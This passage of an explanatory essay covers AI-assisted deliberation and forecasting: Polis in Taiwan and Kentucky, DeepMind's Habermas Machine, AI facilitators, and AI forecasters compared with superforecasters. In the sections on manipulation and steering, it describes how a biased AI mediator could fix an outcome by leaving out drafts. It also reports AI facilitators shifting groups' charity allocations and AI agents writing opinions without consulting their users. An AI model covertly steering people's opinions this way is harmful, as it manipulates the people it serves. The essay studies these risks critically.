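An idea that a few early voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it. In the conversations Gelauff studied, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. It is uncertain how much of this comes from the formula. A programming error switched off the weighting from March 2025 to July 2026, which may help researchers find out.

Organisers also have a large influence. They typically wrote 23 statements before opening a conversation and rejected about 45% of participants' submissions. Some of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off topic, and Polis doesn't notify participants of what happened to their statements.

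### Taiwan's rules for Uber

The best-known use of Polis followed Taiwan's Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which protesters occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. The government invited activists to create a better way to consult young people, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, built the vTaiwan platform, which used Polis. In 2015, participants used it to discuss the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers.

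According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, although Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, puts the number above 4,500. Polis found one group in favour of Uber and another against it. According to MIT Technology Review, participants then looked for statements that could win votes from both sides, such as ones about passenger safety and insurance. Almost everyone approved of seven statements, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be allowed to work for several fleets and platforms. Tang took the statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along similar lines.

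Only about 100 people wrote statements in this conversation, so most participants influenced the search for agreement just by voting. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted about four minutes, and 8.5% of people returned.

The new regulations did not end the dispute. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (The Star, *Uber says disappointed by Taiwan law raising ride-sharing fine to highest level*, 2016). In a statement carried by Fortune (2016), Uber complained that legislators had acted "without consultation". AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) reports that the transport ministry let Uber work through car-rental companies in 2017. Two years later, under pressure from the taxi industry before a presidential election, the ministry ruled that rental services could charge only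 by the hour or day. Uber had to join a government taxi programme, and its fares became almost the same as those of ordinary taxis.

The later rules don't clearly contradict the seven statements. People who want "a fair regulatory regime" can disagree about whether Uber should be free to undercut taxis, and politicians settled that question under pressure from one side.

### Why vTaiwan lost influence

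A conversation about online alcohol sales produced more specific proposals. In 2016, about 450 people helped work out a plan to limit sales to a few distributors, require credit cards and have buyers collect their orders from convenience stores, so that children could not easily buy alcohol. The government wrote the plan into a bill within weeks. The bill never became law, because a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills.

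vTaiwan's website claimed in August 2018 that 80% of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action". But Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, quotes one of the platform's creators, the former legislator Jason Hsu, as saying that nobody has used it for a major decision since that year. Hsu's explanation is that legislators don't take it seriously because they have no duty to adopt its recommendations. Tang adds that most of the volunteers moved to pandemic work in 2020. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes what remained by 2025: five to seven active volunteers, events with about 50 participants, and no direct government support.

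Join, the government's own petition platform, has lasted better. Officials committed in advance to give a reasoned response to any proposal with 5,000 supporters. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 proposals had reached that number, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. In one early case, 6,100 people backed a petition for easier access to menstrual cups, and the authorities approved it in 2017.

Officials with a duty to respond can still refuse, but they have to give reasons that the public can judge. The duty also gives people some assurance that taking part is worthwhile. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, observes that over three decades, excellent consultations have often had no effect on policy, while more modest ones have sometimes changed it. Better software alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

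### Principles for a language model

A company can act on a consultation without waiting for a legislature. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to have the public draft principles for an AI model. Gelauff reports that they consulted a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults.

Polis suits the task of asking the public how an AI system should behave, because participants' short statements can become instructions with little rewriting. The question is also largely about values, so a majority is less likely to agree on something false. But the company that commissions the exercise still decides how much of the result to use, much as Taiwan's government did.

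### Bowling Green's million votes

In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to help plan for rapid growth in and around Bowling Green. From 14 February to 17 March, people could say what they wanted to see in the community over the next 25 years. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports that 7,890 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and 1,034,868 responses, an average of about 131 responses each.

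Few officials would have time to read all the responses. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, processed them with Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini language model. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, Sensemaker grouped the ideas by theme, picked out the most prominent and measured how much agreement each received. The published report covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

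Google Cloud's marketing piece *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. The survey result shows that residents were hopeful, which is useful for a local government to know, but it isn't evidence about the plan itself. MIT Technology Review (2025) argued that the real test is whether the government acts on the results. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) sets out a way to do so, in which community leaders identify shared priorities and recommend projects. It will take years to learn whether the county builds anything it would not have built anyway.

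Other governments have adapted the software. Gelauff's list of recent versions includes one for Britain's Department for Education and a national system in Finland. By August 2026 the Finnish system had switched to Red Dwarf, a separate program that recreates Polis's calculations. A Japanese interface also appeared that year.

### What language models add, and what they can distort

The original software groups people using only their votes, so it does not need to process the meaning of any statement. Language models can do the tasks that require reading. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tried Anthropic's Claude on several of these tasks and found summaries especially promising, although the limited amount of text the model could take in at once affected their quality. A presentation by Wright on Polis 2.0, a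 newer version, describes AI-written reports that update as people vote. It also lists planned features that would advise moderators and help participants write statements.

Even small changes in wording can do damage. At a vTaiwan event about an anti-fraud law, volunteers used AI to remove emotional language from participants' opinions. One opinion contained a Mandarin word that can mean an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws stolen money for a criminal gang. The AI changed it to "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. A mistake like this is worse before the vote than in the final report, because it makes people vote on an opinion that nobody expressed.

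Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. In the imaginary town, a report that "82% of residents support the car park" would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that 18 of the 20 cyclists did not support it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that AI summaries may under-represent minority views and may change with the order in which the model receives contributions. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 others judge summaries, because language models often disagreed with people when judging them.

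vTaiwan's answer is to let participants vote on whether a summary describes their side correctly. This is a good check if enough members of each group take part. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes further standards, including that readers should be able to trace a summary back to the original contributions. With Polis that is fairly easy, because a report can show the statements and votes beside each conclusion.

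Choosing a few statements to represent a conversation is also a form of summary, even without a language model. In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) used a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of choosing the statements. People felt better represented by a method based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by Polis's own method.

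### Who votes, and how often

Participants in most Polis conversations choose to join, so the results may not reflect the wider public. Most participants at vTaiwan's recent events were between 20 and 40, well educated and digitally skilled. The scoring formula prevents a large group from winning by numbers alone, but it can't represent groups that didn't take part.

Random selection is the usual remedy. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, followed the Bowling Green conversation with a national project called We the People. The American broadcaster PBS reports that it involved about 2,500 randomly chosen people, five from each congressional district, with checks that the whole sample matched the country in age, race, party and education. Organisers can also combine an open conversation with a small assembly of randomly selected citizens, as Austria did in 2022, when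 more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that informed a national climate assembly. Barry's *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies* describes six ways to combine the two.

Random selection also makes it harder to vote twice. In its basic form, Polis recognises people by a cookie, a small file in their web browser, so anyone who deletes the file can return as a new participant. A program could do the same thing many times over, and the veto that protects minorities would help it. Suppose 25 fake accounts vote alike on enough statements to form a third group in the imaginary town, and all of them reject the road repair. Their smoothed agreement rate is 1/27, or about 0.04, and the proposal's score falls from 0.54 to 0.02:

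61/82 × 16/22 × 1/27 = 0.02

Gelauff excluded only two of 271 conversations because of doubts about the votes, which suggests that obvious manipulation has been rare, though careful manipulation would be hard to detect. Organisers can require people to log in, but this makes taking part less convenient and less private. Buterin favours proofs of citizenship that don't reveal who someone is, which could reduce the loss of privacy.

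### Agreement without a test of accuracy

Critics also worry that a search for agreement will produce only bland statements. The Uber conversation partly supports this, since few people oppose safety or fair rules. But agreement can be more specific. When more than 10,000 people voted on Join about caning as a punishment for drunk driving and other crimes, they split into three camps on caning itself but agreed on statements about prevention. Officials then considered alcohol locks for cars and confiscating drunk drivers' vehicles.

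A harder problem is that people vote on each statement separately. Three-quarters of every group might support lower taxes and three-quarters a new hospital, without anyone having decided how to pay for the hospital. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at ranking options. Its results are more useful as a starting point for negotiation than as a substitute for it.

Researchers have mostly measured participation, agreement and whether people feel represented. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan process on AI regulation in which people voted on divisive statements before and after discussing them. Its "consensus index" is the share of responses that match the majority opinion. If 60% of people believe something before a discussion and 80% believe it afterwards, the index rises from 0.6 to 0.8 whether or not the belief is true.

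None of these studies tested whether taking part made people's beliefs more accurate. In the Uber conversation, the two groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer than taxi drivers, which accident records could have helped to settle. Polis recorded this as a difference of opinion, and the groups agreed that safety was important. Organisers could learn more about accuracy by asking participants a few factual questions with known answers before and after a conversation.

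## The Habermas Machine as a mediator for small groups

Polis shows a community which statements its members already agree on, but leaves people to turn them into a common position. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, drafts that position for them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

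The machine is a caucus mediator, which means it deals with each person privately and then proposes something everyone might accept. Group members never talk to one another.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first had five minutes to write an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly then drafted 16 possible group statements.

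A second, smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 drafts. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeated this simulated election to produce several winning drafts. The members themselves then rated and ranked these drafts, and the same voting rule chose one as the group's statement.

Next, everyone wrote a private criticism of that statement. The machine used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the top-ranked statements from the two rounds.

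The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. The trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, though that might not hold for current models.

### Counting the votes

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose nine people consider three statements about the voting age: lower it to 16 for all elections, lower it to 16 for local elections only, or keep it at 18. Two of them want to keep it at 18 but rank the local-only option last, because it would create two voting ages.

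| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All elections | Local only | Keep 18 |
| 3 | Local only | Keep 18 | All elections |
| 2 | Keep 18 | All elections | Local only |

"All elections" beats "local only" by 6 votes to 3, "local only" beats "keep 18" by 7 to 2, and "keep 18" beats "all elections" by 5 to 4. Each statement loses once, so none beats both of the others.

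The Schulze method resolves this by counting indirect wins as well. "All elections" beats "local only", which beats "keep 18", and the chain is as strong as its weakest link:

min(6, 7) = 6

"Keep 18" beats "all elections" directly with only 5 votes, so "all elections" ranks higher. "Local only" can reach "all elections" only through "keep 18", and the weakest link in that chain is 5:

min(7, 5) = 5

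This is weaker than the 6 votes by which "all elections" beats "local only", so "all elections" wins. The method also works when some drafts are near-copies, which is likely with 16 drafts. Five slightly different versions of "local only" would not split that position's votes.

### What the human mediators had to do

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. They did not lead a discussion. In this experiment, neither the human mediators nor the machine revised a statement after criticism.

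Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with its statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for their greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105). A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

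The machine was therefore somewhat better than a motivated amateur at writing a compromise from a few short texts, and much faster, taking seconds rather than several minutes. The experiment didn't test it against professional mediators, who can also ask questions and find out which objections matter most.

Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it because they had worked on it for longer, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then judge statements that either used or ignored them. The statements that used the criticisms ranked higher.

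### How far people moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points after deliberation. One person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

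Another 372 people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their level of agreement didn't change. This suggests that reading other people's views isn't enough to increase agreement within a group. But these participants didn't talk to each other either, so the experiment can't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary discussion. Groups also converged when the winning statement came from a human mediator, which suggests that a good common text may matter more than who writes it.

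The researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Nevertheless, the majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority side grew in 20% to 26%.

### A citizens' assembly without experts

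In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. They considered nine questions using the same procedure, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
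| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

On asylum, the shift turned a minority into a narrow majority, so it matters whether the machine pushed people in that direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. They found a small positive relationship that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). This is weak evidence against bias, because the test could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, not how persuasively the machine presented each side's arguments.

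Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not. The example system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine as a tool for seeking common ground among people who are "already informed". Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They recommend using it within a larger process that includes expert testimony. Nobody measured whether participants' factual beliefs became more accurate as their views converged.

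### Groups with a right answer to find

Later experiments put AI into live discussions, and some used tasks with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, so the group had to combine them to find the right candidate. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for alternatives when people agreed too quickly. It was not given the facts about the candidates.

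Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate. With one, 56.5% did, whether it addressed the whole group or advised each member privately. However, a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes more common in general. Some of the gain may therefore come from a third member joining two who were already right. Groups whose members were advised privately didn't share significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator, even though more of them chose correctly.

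*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found no such improvement among 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions. The task was probably harder, because everybody's initial information favoured the same wrong city, whereas the members of Córdova's groups each started by favouring a different candidate. The AI facilitator also used an older model and wrote every 90 seconds, while the one in Córdova's study waited until it judged that a message would help. AI can help a group find the truth in some conditions, but it may struggle when everyone begins with the same mistake.

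### The objection that nobody answered anybody

Critics of the Habermas Machine object that deliberation is valuable because people have to answer one another. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the machine gives people a secondary role, in which they write opinions and rank statements alone and never have to defend a reason against someone who rejects it. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe) questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never proposed organising deliberation around reaching consensus. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas himself complained in a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were using his name for publicity.

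The experiments can't settle this objection, because people can approve of a well-written compromise without understanding the other side. Someone who opposes lowering the voting age to 16 might accept a sentence about "valuing young people's voices" and still not know why anyone wants the change. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but a stronger test would be to have them explain the opposing case and let its supporters judge the explanation.

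Replying in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) grant that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust and empathy. They add that people may also be more honest in private, when nobody can judge them. Their main argument is that a policy usually affects far more people than can fit in a room, and only those who attend get the benefits of meeting. They also point out that people can agree on a statement without sharing the same convictions. The statement can record what the group still disagrees about and set the agenda for a later debate.

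Some designs use AI but still have people talk to each other directly. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether thinking through their views with a chatbot before a live discussion helped people deliberate, using 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Groups whose members used the chatbot had better discussions than groups whose members reflected alone or not at all. The measure of quality included how well people justified their arguments and whether they respected opposing ones. The effects were fairly small (0.27 and 0.31 standard deviations) but largest in groups that disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported understanding opposing arguments better.

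Automated moderators are already in use outside the laboratory. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes consultations in six middle-income countries on a Stanford University platform. The platform's software managed the speaking queue in video discussions of eight to ten people, prompted those who had not volunteered to talk and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Participants also read briefing materials and questioned experts. They did most of the thinking themselves, which avoids much of the critics' objection, but the process took each person about ten hours.

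### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine takes little of people's time, but the experiments tested it only on groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues warn that with many more opinions, it might write bland statements with little content, and people would struggle to check whether it had made up some of the opinions in its summary. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

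Seating would then become important. If each level simply followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at six tables in each of six clusters:

6 × 6 × 6 = 216

Fewer than 22% of the residents could decide the outcome, so an organiser shouldn't choose who sits at each table. Random seating would make such an extreme result very unlikely, and the machine is also meant to write compromises instead of following majorities.

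Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *Habermolt* and let AI agents deliberate while their users were away. Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's creators, took part in the project. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, writes opinions and ranks statements. A Schulze vote then picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 users who submitted opinions through the platform's own agents did. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Such agreement may come from the models' tendencies as much as from the users' views.

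The platform's winning statements also tended to be vague. AI judges considered them more representative of the agents' views than statements from nine other methods, but rated them only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. When the researchers asked a model to be specific, this rating rose to between 2.9 and 3.9, but the statements became less representative.

Groups of AI agents also agree more readily than groups of people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's, and their consensus did not track accuracy.

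### Misstated opinions and missing drafts

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. In the voting-age example, three people like "local only" best and "all elections" least. If they wrote that they wanted to keep the age at 18, the machine would predict that they ranked "keep 18" first. That statement would beat each of the others by 5 votes to 4. By misstating their opinions and ranking the drafts to match, the three would get their second choice instead of their last.

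Tessler and colleagues expect that people who use the machine repeatedly might learn how to manipulate it. To do this reliably, they would need to know roughly what everyone else thinks, which is difficult when opinions are private. Because the voting rule uses only rankings, nobody gains extra votes by claiming to feel strongly. But a false criticism might still sway the revised statement, since the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

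A biased mediator would have an easier time, because it decides which statements people can choose from. With the nine honest rankings, it could make any of the three statements win by leaving one out:

| Missing draft | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | Keep 18 | 5 to 4 |
| Keep 18 | All elections | 6 to 3 |
| All elections | Local only | 7 to 2 |

The votes would be counted fairly each time. The trick works so well here because each statement loses to one of the others, but even without such a cycle, a mediator can always stop the strongest statement from winning by not drafting it. Group members could ask for the missing option in their criticisms, but the mediator would still write the revision. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure a representative range of drafts.

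Steering can also happen without any intention to deceive. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three divide real money among charities. In their second study, with 675 people, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller than groups with no facilitator did. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often praised it for including everyone, although they did not contribute more equally to the discussion.

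Small biases may grow when people keep communicating through the same system. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a feedback loop in which a biased AI system alters the opinions people exchange, and the bias builds up as they influence one another. It also cites research showing that developers can control which opinions a model expresses.

One safeguard would be to publish all the drafts and let participants add their own. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their votes, so that they can correct any mistakes. This would be especially useful for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences language models may predict less accurately. But it would work only if people checked, and most of Habermolt's users did not.

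## AI forecasters and prediction markets

Forecasting is the easiest epistemic tool to check. If someone gives a 70% chance that inflation will be above 3% in December, the forecast can eventually be compared with the official figure, however well they argued for it, whereas many questions that groups deliberate about have no answer that anyone can check. Forecasting is also a fair test for AI, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist yet.

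The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with much better records and called them superforecasters. Researchers now use them as the standard for measuring AI.

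### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between that number and the forecast. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The final score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

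Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is only part of a good score. Suppose it rains on 40 of 50 cloudy days and on 10 of 50 clear ones, and three people forecast the weather on all 100 days.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain on cloudy days | Chance of rain on clear days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
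| Careful | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

The undecided forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The careful forecaster gets the best Brier score. The score rewards people for reporting what they think, because someone who believes an event is 80% likely should expect a worse score if they claim more certainty.

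### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody sees enough profit in moving it further. The price is then a rough average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much money they risk, and outsiders can read 60 cents as a 60% chance.

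According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

Long waits also distort prices. If savings earn 5% a year, a certain dollar in two years is worth only 91 cents today:

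1 / 1.05² = 0.907

Unless the market pays interest, traders may therefore value a certainty at 91%.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through the research. The program breaks a question into smaller ones, then searches for news and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. GreeneiBot2, which won that tournament, runs several research tools at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question.

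The model then looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If 3 of 30 comparable companies had filed within a similar period, the model might start at 10% and adjust for the latest news. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that ran the tournament, uses a standard prompt for this step to ask its own bots how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. Metaculus also reminds the bots that the world usually changes slowly.

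Next, the program combines several estimates. Suppose two models give an event chances of 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the forecasts themselves gives 70%, which scores 0.09. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weak forecaster with unusual errors can add more than a strong one that duplicates the rest.

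Finally, the program can correct for over- or underconfidence. If events it gave a 100% chance have happened only 80% of the time, it can report 80% instead. This correction would improve the overconfident weather forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.16.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. More elaborate systems seem to perform better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, which Metaculus built around a Claude model, came 33rd out of more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Cup.

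Luck can decide who comes first in a large contest, so a separate Metaculus series is more informative. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 82% of the professionals' probability, for example 41% when the professionals said 50%.

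| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap too small to show that the professionals were ahead. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus made the same point after the spring season, when the true score could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37.

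The best professionals still outperform the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, gives a similar picture. Its index runs from 50 for someone who always answers 50% to 100 for someone who is always certain and right. Harford reports 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10:

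(1 − 0.689)² = 0.097

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the adjustment for different questions gets less reliable over time, and promises a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus series avoids the problem of adjusting for different questions because people and bots answer the same ones in the same season, so it is the better evidence that the gap has nearly closed.

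### Copying the market

Good Judgment also objects that AI may be repeating information already in market prices. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current price. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't either, so this weakness isn't unique to AI.

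The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it did only as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, so a forecast of 100% had a Brier score of 0 and one of 92% scored 0.0064. A single decision is very little evidence of who forecasts better, though Good Judgment presents this one as a sign of superior judgement.

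Trading profits would be stronger evidence, since a bot that copies the price has no reason to trade. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that:

35 / 2,000,000 = 0.0000175

Alexander believed the founder, but people with losing bots rarely talk about them at conferences. An audited record of many bots would be more convincing than the results of the best one.

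### Whether people forecast better with AI

An accurate AI forecaster doesn't necessarily make its users better at forecasting. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test from November 2023, in which 991 people answered six questions about the following month, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea and how many commercial flights would be operating on New Year's Eve.

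The researchers, who included Tetlock, randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow superforecasters' methods. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, given to the comparison group, was an older, weaker model told not to make forecasts. The table shows people's average errors, scaled so that different questions could be compared.

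| Questions | Weak model, no forecasts | Good-advice assistant | Poor-advice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| All except one about Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Refugees and migrants | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Both GPT-4 assistants reduced forecasting errors, one by 24% and the other by 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The good assistant did better only when Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question, which they decided to do after seeing the data.

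Surprisingly, bad advice helped. When the researchers asked the poor-advice assistant directly, its forecast for refugees and migrants was 471% too high, and people who used it did hardly better on that question than the comparison group. Its forecast for flights was 46% too high, while the good assistant's was 4% too low, yet people who used the poor-advice assistant had the smaller error. These people can't all have copied its forecasts, although it may have given different numbers to different people.

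A likely explanation is that people could enter any number. Someone who has no idea whether there are thousands or millions of flights gains a lot from an estimate of roughly the right size, even if it is off by 46%. Such an estimate would give people useful information without improving their reasoning. The trial can't show whether this explanation is right, because the comparison group had a weaker model and also received no forecasts. The 2024 results are also out of date as a measure of AI, since neither GPT-4 assistant could search the internet.

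Suppose an analyst gives an event a 40% chance, an AI system forecasts 20%, and the analyst switches to 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the analyst's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.04, whether the analyst understood the reasons for the forecast or just copied the number. The difference would appear on a question where the AI was badly wrong, or on new questions the analyst had to answer alone. In a study of misinformation, Rani and colleagues tested people on new items they had to judge alone and found no lasting gain.

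A later and much smaller trial looked at how people use the advice. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams a language model. It sorted the model's users by whether they adopted its answer, used it to check their own guess, or reasoned back and forth with it. People's own abilities predicted the results better than the models' test scores did. But people chose how to use the model, so the trial can't show whether reasoning with it makes people more accurate or whether able people tend to use it that way.

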